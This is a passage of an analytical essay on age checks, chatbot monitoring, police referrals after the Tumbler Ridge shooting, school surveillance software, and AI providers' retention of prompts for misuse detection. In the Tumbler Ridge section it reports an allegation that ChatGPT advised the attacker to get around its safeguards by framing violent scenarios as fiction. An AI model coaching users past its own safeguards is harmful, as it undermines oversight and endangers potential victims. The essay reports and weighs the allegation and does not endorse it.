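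That number greatly overstates the effect on children, because a child can hold several accounts and open new ones. In a study of more than 4,000 children and families, eSafety found that the share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth after three months, from 52.4% to 42.1%. Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban* reports that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media in some form. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a separate study that put the figure at 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds after six months.

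EducationHQ reported that complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse in January and February 2026 hadn't changed notably from a year earlier. But complaints are a poor measure of harm, and two months is a short time. Any benefits to sleep or mental health could take longer to appear than the two years eSafety's study will run.

The regulator blames the platforms. In March it announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and in June the government said it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). A platform facing that fine has a strong reason to ask more people for documents. But some of the failures can be fixed without collecting more data from every user. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* lists poor ways to report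 a child's account among these failures, and a parent's report affects only one account.

### The Discord leak

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach involving a customer service contractor might have exposed photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about age. Many of the victims had therefore presumably submitted their IDs because an age check had wrongly judged them too young.

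The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, told Ofcom about what appears to be the same breach. It said that the contractor's system was not designed for sensitive data and that holding less would have reduced the damage. The association's members sell specialist checks, so it has an interest in saying this, but deleting documents sooner does reduce the number a breach can expose. A service that receives 1,000 documents a day and deletes each after an hour holds about 42 at any moment. If it deletes them after seven days, as Persona promises to, it holds 7,000, and if it never deletes them, it has 365,000 after a year. Reviewers need to keep a document until they decide an appeal, which may take days, but the service can store the decision as a yes or no.

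The leak doesn't refute the case for age checks, because most checks scan the user's face and some never send the image off the device. But it does make the checks less protective. Among British pornography users who had chosen not to prove their age, 96% gave concerns about personal data as a reason. Each leak gives adults another reason to prefer sites that don't check, and those sites become easier for children to find as they attract more visitors.

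### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

In June 2025, a few months before Discord's disclosure, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton. The law requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with an identity document or transaction records. The law forbids whoever checks their age from keeping identifying information.

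The judges disagreed mainly about how strictly to review the law. Under strict scrutiny, the usual standard when a government restricts speech because of its content, Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. The six judges in the majority applied intermediate scrutiny instead. They reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. Texas therefore didn't have to prove that filters on children's devices would be less effective. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny, but would have upheld the law if Texas had no less burdensome way to achieve its aim.

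The ruling leaves open whether a state can require age checks for social media, where most speech is lawful for children as well as adults. It also doesn't settle how much data a check may collect, or whether a law would be upheld without a ban like Texas's on keeping that data. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media while a legal challenge continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order, but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

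## Reading chatbot conversations for signs of violence or suicide

People tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone else, including that they want to kill themselves or somebody else. Like predicting a user's age from their messages, checking those messages for danger needs little new data. But it can expose the conversation to other people, such as a reviewer who reads it and a parent or police officer who is told about it.

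### From a message to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how a message to ChatGPT can lead the company to contact the police. Software first looks for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. When it flags something, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns over time, since a novelist and a would-be attacker could write the same violent sentence. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. If investigators see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police, even if the user never mentioned a target, a method or a time. Banned users can appeal, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a police referral, and the person may not learn of it until the police contact them.

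OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. ChatGPT directs them to helplines, and in 2025 the company said it didn't automatically refer them to the police because it wanted to respect their privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Teenagers have less privacy. If software and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, OpenAI may alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, without showing them the conversation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that the company would contact the authorities if a suicidal teenager was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents. In August 2026 OpenAI was also planning alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). In April it announced that adults would soon be able to at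 least choose who finds out, by naming a trusted contact.

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, may show a banner with helplines and a tool for writing a personal safety plan. Anthropic tells users that detection software separate from Claude triggers the banner. The company's policy on government requests lets it disclose user data if it believes an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death.

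A banner can help someone without a stranger reading what they wrote. The chatbot can also refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI said in October 2026 that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To be justified, human review and police referrals have to prevent harm that these milder measures would miss.

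### A million people a week

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. Spending five minutes reviewing each person's conversations would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff. OpenAI could probably afford that, but strangers would be reading more than a million very private conversations every week.

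Only a small share of these people will die by suicide. The World Health Organization counts roughly 727,000 suicides a year, or about 14,000 a week. ChatGPT's users were about a tenth of the world's population, so at the average rate about 1,400 of them would die by suicide each week. Even if all 1,400 had shown signs in their conversations beforehand, they would be about one in 860 of the users who did. Attempts are perhaps 20 times as common as deaths, so counting attempts instead would raise the share to about one in 43.

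The other 42 may still be in great distress, so showing all of them a helpline makes sense, but sending the police to all of them would not, because some would find the visit frightening or end up in hospital against their will. OpenAI has published no similar estimate for users who show signs of planning violence.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

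The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's software had flagged the account over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed it and some wanted to alert Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm looking into claims against the company. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered referring the account to police. The company's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time.

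Only after the attacker's name became public did OpenAI discover that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article doesn't describe its sources, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers further allegations about conversations in the months before the shooting. If those conversations took place after the June ban, the reviewers could not have seen them when they made their decision. If the allegations are true, a chatbot that refused more reliably would have been a less intrusive safeguard than a report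 to the police.

OpenAI met with provincial officials the day after the shooting and didn't mention the account, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A day later, it asked the province how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police to the account.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under its newer, more flexible criteria if it found the account today. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks of the software's thresholds for flagging conversations. OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria several months before her letter, and therefore before the attack. If it had reviewed its earlier bans under the new criteria, it might have found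 this account in time.

A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The RCMP said afterwards that officers had already been to the family's home several times over the attacker's mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report about violent scenarios might have led them to look at the guns again, or they might have filed it and done nothing for eight months. But the ban alone didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT.

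Canadian authorities have criticised OpenAI but don't appear to have published any formal findings. After meeting the company in February, AI minister Evan Solomon said he expected it to report credible warning signs quickly when public safety was at stake, instead of reviewing them internally, according to Lethbridge News Now. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, as JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports. The province sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to warn the police. The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, but OpenAI has asked a court to review an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

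Any judgement of OpenAI's decision has to allow for hindsight, because the June account looks like an obvious warning now that everyone knows what its owner did. To judge whether the threshold was too high, the inquest would need the number of other accounts staff considered referring that year and the number of those users who went on to hurt someone. OpenAI hasn't published either number.

### More than 200 referrals

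OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of the year. OpenAI may therefore now report users on its own initiative more often than governments request their content.

The company says the referrals help to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo notes that it didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The company's evidence was two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Police held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The other is about a cyberstalking case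 in Florida.

The fullest public account of a referral concerns a 25-year-old man in Palm Beach County, Florida, who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. In May 2026, federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. When deputies checked on the woman, she had many screenshots of harassing and threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on USA Today. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a South Korean report, adds that his lawyer said he owned no guns. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but her screenshots confirmed that he was a danger to her, and the referral brought police to her.

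In this case, the police received only the man's messages and none of ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains of the same thing. The replies could show that a conversation was fiction, or that the chatbot had encouraged the user. OpenAI has an interest in whether its chatbot did, so it shouldn't decide whether investigators see the replies.

Anthropic's published figures don't include police referrals for violence. Its *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million accounts banned for all reasons in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, about 11%. A mistaken ban is easy to reverse, unlike an arrest that follows a mistaken referral.

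The press has reported two cases in which Anthropic referred users to law enforcement. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who wrote on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

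Brinsa, a consultant, criticizes Anthropic for not publishing its threshold for calling the police or explaining who makes the decision, but doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet. It is hard to see how it could have, since it had no way to check either threat from the text, just as Waymo's remote staff couldn't tell a toy gun from a real one. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI publishes a threshold, and it has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. It hasn't committed to including the outcomes of referrals, which would show how many were false alarms.

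### What school software has found

American schools have scanned pupils' writing for much longer. Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian check documents, emails and chats on school accounts for signs of suicide, violence and bullying, then alert school staff. Pupils usually can't opt out, and the software may scan poems and history essays along with messages to friends.

The Associated Press obtained the alerts from one school district, Lawrence in Kansas, through a public records request. Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 came from homework. Gaggle flagged one college essay, which a student was editing for a friend, because it contained the words "mental health". But staff took about 400 alerts seriously, which is a high share for such rare dangers. These figures rely on staff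 judgements in a single district, and they don't show how many students in trouble the software missed.

Some alerts have probably saved lives. Some school staff interviewed for a 2023 report by RAND, an American research institute, described pupils at risk of suicide whom the software had flagged. Gaggle, which sells such software, claims to have saved thousands of lives, but it can't know how many of those pupils would have died without its alerts. RAND found no comprehensive research on how these programs affect suicide prevention. A trial could introduce the software in randomly chosen districts first and compare their hospital admissions for self-harm with those in other districts, but nobody appears to have run one.

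In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations of children, according to the Associated Press. Some of the children may have been close to death and others may have learned that writing about their feelings gets them committed to a hospital, but the count doesn't show how many were in each group.

The harm to some pupils is well documented. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl responded to her friends' teasing with an offensive joke about killing people. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. She was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the product and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. But state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which gave staff little discretion to treat it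 as a joke.

Alerts have harmed other pupils by what they revealed. In Durham, North Carolina, an alert about self-harm led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family, and the district stopped using Gaggle. In a 2022 survey of high school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 29% of LGBTQ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Many of them may have been thinking of the same classmate, so the share who were outed themselves could be lower.

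Storing alerts also creates a risk that outsiders will read them. When reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked a district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, they received nearly 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. Anyone with the links could open the screenshots without a password. The software could have alerted a counsellor without leaving a permanent copy that outsiders could read.

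### The duty to warn and the fear of being reported

Supporters of police referrals often compare AI companies with therapists. In 1969, a student at the University of California killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist had told the campus police, who briefly detained the student, but nobody warned Tarasoff. In 1976, California's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient threatens. Many other states then adopted some form of this duty.

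The principle seems to apply to companies as well. If an employee at OpenAI reads a credible plan to kill a particular woman, her safety matters more than the user's privacy. But a therapist has met the patient, can ask what they meant and may be able to calm them down, while a reviewer has only the text and usually can't ask anything. A therapist's duty is also limited to their own patients, whereas an AI company would have to search hundreds of millions of people's conversations to find the dangerous ones. Because those are so rare, the search would be much more prone to false alarms.

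Opponents worry that people who expect a report will stop talking. People could die as a result, because therapists and chatbots can't help with a plan they never hear about. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across American states as they adopted different versions of the therapists' duty to warn, and found that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided treating dangerous people. The states did not adopt these laws at random, so something else may explain part of the rise. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that more reporting means less violence.

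For a 2020 paper, the psychologists Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts, and 70% cited fear of practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation. The sample is small and includes only people who had hidden such thoughts, so it can't show how common this is. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58% of students at schools that monitored them agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts online because of the monitoring. These answers are self-reported, and some of the withheld thoughts may have been insults rather than requests for help.

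No published study seems to have measured this effect among chatbot users. Al-Sibai reported an angry reaction online after OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that it might report threats to the police. Two months later, the company still found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning among more than a million users a week. That suggests most people hadn't stopped talking, but many had probably never heard of the policy, which didn't refer suicidal adults to the police. OpenAI could learn more by checking whether users in British Columbia disclosed less than users elsewhere after the Tumbler Ridge coverage.

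The evidence so far supports OpenAI's distinction between violence and suicide. A threat to someone else endangers a person who has no say in the conversation, and the Florida stalking case shows that a referral can reach her. A suicidal adult is more likely to lose help if talking leads to a police visit, and a helpline or trusted contact carries much less of that risk.

Whether the law should require companies to report conversations to the police is a harder question. In Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, experts said that Canada had an opportunity to consider such a duty after the shooting. A legal duty would stop a company from quietly setting its reporting threshold too high. But a company that faces heavy penalties for a missed attack and none for a false alarm will report almost anything, and the police will then have to distinguish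 jokes from real plans, which they failed to do in Tennessee.

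## Keeping customers' prompts to detect misuse of AI models

A hospital that uses an AI model to summarise medical records sends the model's provider private information about patients who may not know the model exists. Banks and law firms send similar information about their clients. Many of these businesses used to have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider kept no copy of their prompts or the model's responses. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering those terms for its most capable models, saying it couldn't detect sophisticated misuse without a record. By September it had announced a way for business customers to hold the record themselves.

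### Questions that look harmless alone

A provider can check each request as it arrives and then delete it. OpenAI's older safety checks for customers with zero data retention work this way, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). These checks can catch a request that is dangerous by itself, but they can't connect it with one from last week.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Houze said in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that each question looks like ordinary research, but together they might reveal an attempted cyberattack.

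A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose a service has a million ordinary accounts and ten that belong to attackers. In a month, 2% of ordinary accounts ask about software weaknesses, 2% about remote access and 2% about security tools, while the attackers ask about all three. Flagging every account that asks about software weaknesses would catch the ten attackers and 20,000 harmless accounts. Flagging only accounts that ask about all three would still catch the attackers. If harmless users' interests in the three topics were unrelated, it would also flag about eight harmless accounts (1,000,000 × 0.02³), so more than half of the flags would be correct.

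But the three topics are related, because IT security staff ask about all of them as part of their jobs. If these staff hold 1% of the ordinary accounts, the software would flag about 10,000 harmless people along with the ten attackers, and only one flag in a thousand would be correct. A longer record rules out coincidences, but it doesn't distinguish an attacker from a professional who studies attacks. Someone who knows the customer's staff could tell them apart much more easily.

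A customer's past prompts also help to detect stolen logins. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes misuse by people who had stolen business customers' credentials. A thief's requests might look normal coming from another company, so the software has to compare them with the customer's usual requests. OpenAI also wants to catch AI agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop.

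In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out that any system that detects behaviour over time has to keep some information. But it may not have to keep the full text. In Houze's example, the software could store three topic labels with their dates and delete the questions. OpenAI's ordinary monitoring logs already hold data of this kind, such as the results of automatic checks, alongside prompts and responses.

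Unlike labels, the full text of prompts lets a reviewer see that a flagged conversation was innocent and lets engineers search the past month for a type of attack they have just learned about. The safety gain from keeping prompts is whatever these abilities add to a system that keeps only labels.

### Anthropic's rule and its revision

By default, Anthropic keeps certain models' prompts and responses for at least 30 days. This rule took effect on 9 June 2026 with two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six, including Fable 5.2. Customers with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models, but had to give it up wherever they wanted to use the covered ones.

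Anthropic said its software can detect espionage by governments and campaigns to steal and ransom data only by looking across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored data, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations for reasons such as an automatic flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic also ruled out using the data for purposes unrelated to safety, including training.

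These limits are much stricter than Waymo's, but the 30-day limit has exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, also declined, because running its verified tests would have exposed its private questions. A rule meant to make the model safer therefore also hindered an independent test of what the model could do.

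In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It still considered the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI didn't do the same. On 19 August, about a week after the risk report, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that Anthropic had been developing something similar with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention for their own internal business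 applications. Anthropic has since extended this to Fable 5.2.

OpenAI seems to be further ahead with its rollout. It began introducing its system to customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consulting firm Convective. In late November, OpenAI's terms listed the system as an option, while Anthropic's help page still described its safeguards as being introduced in phases from the autumn. Customers have to apply, and applying doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

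### How the two designs work

The companies describe their systems in similar terms:

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the stored text sits | In the customer's cloud storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | In the customer's cloud storage, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer, for text on OpenAI's servers; the customer can also add its own key to text in its own storage | The customer, if it chooses this |
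| What analyses the text | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software |
| What leaves the system | The type and severity of an alert go to OpenAI, and the full alert goes to the customer | Flags go to the customer |
| Who investigates a flag | The customer, though OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | The customer |

Convective explains that OpenAI's version stores an exchange when an automatic check flags it as suspicious or the system picks it as part of a sample. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage. They expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy. If the customer has added its own key, OpenAI can't decrypt the record with OpenAI's key alone.

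The name "zero data retention" overstates what this arrangement does, because the customer must still keep a 30-day record. But storing a selection of prompts is less intrusive than storing all of them. How well that selection supports detection over time depends on how readily the first check flags faintly suspicious requests, since the argument for keeping history is that some requests don't look dangerous by themselves.

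Anthropic's software analyses a "rolling window" of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen logins. Customers can separately choose to store the data themselves, to hold the keys and to have only automatic review. If a business chooses only the first option, Anthropic's reviewers may still be able to read its prompts. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

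Accounts differ on how long customers will have to keep the data. The Stack reported in September that customers could apply their own retention policies, while DeepLearning.AI's article says that the 30-day requirement will stay. Both could be right if 30 days is a minimum.

### What the keys protect

Even if the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider's software can read the data, because it has to decrypt a prompt to judge whether the prompt is dangerous. This is true wherever the prompt is stored. DeepLearning.AI's article makes this point by distinguishing a company whose employees can't see the data from one whose systems can't. The customer therefore has to trust that the software reports only what the provider said it would.

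Engineers can reduce the trust this requires. Confidential computing runs a program inside a sealed part of a processor, where even the machine's operator can't see the data. Remote attestation gives customers cryptographic evidence of which program is running there, which they can require before releasing a key. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and that they give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, so he has an interest in the idea, but he also lists problems with it, including appeals, security incidents and software updates.

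Updates are a particular problem for misuse detection, because the software has to change often to keep up with new attacks. A bank can use attestation to confirm that version 12 is running, but not to find out whether version 12 reports more about the bank's employees than version 11 did. Somebody independent would have to inspect each version, or at least each change to what the software can send out.

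In early September, DeepLearning.AI noted that neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI's terms now refer to a technical white paper on its system, and Anthropic had earlier published one on its June retention policy. A company's own paper lets outside experts look for weaknesses in the design, but it can't prove that the company runs the system as described. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible but that verifying it is the hard part.

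### When the customer reviews its own flags

Anthropic says people are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. But many of its customers wanted their own employees to do this review, because the flagged text could contain privileged legal advice or reports about the safety of a drug. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group for the security chiefs of large banks helped define who may look at the data and when.

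When a login is stolen, the customer is probably the best reviewer. A bank can ask its employee whether they sent the requests, and it wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It can also see when an account full of questions about software weaknesses belongs to its own security team, which would clear most of the 10,000 false positives in the example above.

A customer that is itself misusing the model has no reason to report what it finds. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI still learns what type of activity its software detected and can suspend the account. Anthropic announced that flags go directly to the customer, but did not specify whether it also receives them. Anthropic can rely partly on choosing its customers carefully, since a large bank, for example, is unlikely to be a front for hackers.

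OpenAI has to decide with very little information, though. It might get an alert that a hospital's account shows signs of a serious cyber threat, but its staff can't read the conversation to find out whether the hospital was testing its own defences. The hospital can appeal and choose to share the text, but if the text contains patient records, the hospital may have to either expose them to clear its name or accept the penalty.

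Customer control also may not protect the person who typed the prompt. In these contracts the customer is an employer, so a falsely flagged worker may have their words read by a colleague in the security department. Some people would rather a stranger at Anthropic read them. Anthropic notes that businesses have long monitored their staff for insider threats, and a searchable record of a month's conversations with an AI model could help them do so.

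### Exceptions to zero retention

OpenAI makes an exception for suspected child abuse images, keeping them for a person to review, because American law requires it to report apparent abuse material. This could affect innocent customers, since a children's hospital might well upload pictures like the ones that led Google to report a father.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models, under what it calls Safety Retention, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk. It has to notify the customer in writing first. It can then store content that its software flags as a likely violation, and its staff can read that content.

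As with the targeted searches of private messages that the European Parliament wants, the more intrusive step is meant for cases of suspected serious danger. It allows an investigation that the usual design would prevent, without putting every customer under the same terms. But OpenAI itself decides whether the threshold has been met, while Parliament's version requires a judge to decide.

A separate clause lets OpenAI move a customer to Private Retention, which stores content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers. The terms require written notice but set no threshold for making the move. They rule out human review of the logs unless the law requires it, which suggests that OpenAI expects there to be some way to open them. A business that chose OpenAI to avoid leaving any data with its provider should read these clauses closely. Anthropic's temporary offer is also conditional, because the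 company may change or withdraw it.

These details matter most to businesses that are legally required to keep information secret. Thieves can steal data from a provider's server, and a court can order the provider to preserve it, as one did with OpenAI's chat logs in 2025.

### Whether Anthropic needed to hold the data

Anthropic called its rule essential in August and announced an alternative about three weeks later, which is strong evidence that it didn't have to hold every customer's data itself. Douglas's post suggests that the alternative was already well advanced when the company published its risk report. Even under the June rule, Amazon and Google kept the stored prompts of customers who used Claude through their cloud services.

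However, Anthropic gave up much less than the word "reversal" implies. Its new system changes who keeps the record and who reads the flagged parts, but it still requires a stored record and lets Anthropic's software search it for patterns. Douglas defended monitoring across requests, arguing that unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days, and said that the two companies had reached the same conclusion and the same solution.

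OpenAI's agreement on this point is some evidence for it, because OpenAI was competing for customers who disliked retention and could have gained by telling them that a history of interactions was unnecessary. Instead, it told them that checks on single interactions can miss serious risks. Both companies could still be wrong, or could prefer more monitoring than they need, but they disagreed mainly about who should hold the evidence.

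There is also a reasonable case for having started with the stricter rule, because nobody knew in June how criminals would use the new models and the customer-held system wasn't ready. Provider-held storage could pass the European test of necessity until an equally effective alternative existed, and then fail it. A company that relies on this argument should say from the start that the rule is temporary and keep looking for an alternative. Anthropic evidently did look for one, at least in private.

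The temporary exemption is much harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim. It lets eligible customers use some of the company's most capable models without any stored history, and Anthropic extended it to a newer model in November instead of phasing it out. There are other safeguards: customers have to qualify, they can use the exemption only for internal business applications, and automatic checks still run on every request. But qualifying doesn't prevent someone from stealing a customer's login, and Anthropic gives the use of stolen logins as an example of misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour.

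So Anthropic accepted a risk that it had recently said required keeping prompts. It may have judged that the risk was small for these customers over a few months, and it may be right. If it is, a history of their prompts is useful for monitoring them but not "essential".

### No figure for the benefit of history

Neither OpenAI's announcement and terms nor Anthropic's announcement and help pages give a figure for how much detection improves when the software can check past requests. Both companies argue from examples. The examples are believable, and security teams have used records of past behaviour to find intruders for decades, so the benefit is very unlikely to be zero. But examples can't show whether checking past requests catches one additional attack in a hundred or half of them.

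It also can't show why the record should last 30 days. A much shorter period would cover the hours or days of behaviour Douglas mentioned, but espionage campaigns can last for months, which would support a longer one. Thirty days was already OpenAI's default for its ordinary monitoring logs, so Anthropic may have adopted a familiar number.

The companies could use confirmed cases of misuse to test whether keeping prompts for longer improves detection. They would run the same cases through detectors that could see only the current request, the past day, the past week or the past 30 days, while holding the false-positive rate constant. Suppose the detectors caught 60% of attacks with no history, 80% with one day and 83% with 30 days. The first day would add 20 percentage points and the other 29 days only three. Those three points could still justify the longer period if they included an attack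 on a hospital, but customers could at least see what the extra storage was for.

Such a test could be biased, because a company's confirmed cases are only the ones it detected. If it found them by searching across requests, they would make history look more useful than it is. To reduce this bias, staff could add simulated attacks designed by people who hadn't seen the detector. The test should also contain a realistic proportion of ordinary traffic, including plenty from security professionals.

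The more useful comparison would be with a system that keeps labels and deletes the text. If labels did nearly as well at detecting misuse, neither the provider nor the customer would need to store a month of patients' records and legal advice. The companies have good reasons not to publish exactly what their detectors miss, since attackers would read it too, but they could give the overall figures to an independent evaluator or publish them without describing the attacks.

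### Who was given a choice

Large businesses obtained this change. Anthropic says it held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the hundred American companies with the highest revenue) and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. PYMNTS reports that Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative. Those customers could refuse to buy the new models, and some did.

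Small firms have less influence over these privacy options and may find them harder to use. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and those who want it with Private Safety Processing must also set up their own cloud storage and meet further technical requirements. A two-person law practice may hold secrets as sensitive as a bank's but have no one to manage encryption keys or investigate alerts.

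Consumers didn't have the choice. Anthropic's June rule didn't change its Free, Pro and Max plans because the company already kept those conversations. OpenAI has never offered zero data retention on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, so even consumers who pay can't get it.

Some of this difference is justified. Almost anyone can open a consumer account, and a consumer has no security department to investigate a flag. Many people also want the service to save their conversations. And if nobody at OpenAI could read flagged messages, the company couldn't have given the police the Florida man's threats to kill his former girlfriend.

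But these reasons don't require staff to be able to read unflagged conversations. A consumer service could encrypt saved chats with a key on the user's phone and let automatic checks release only the flagged ones to a reviewer. This would be harder to build than the business version because people lose phones and use several devices. Neither company offers it in its announcement.

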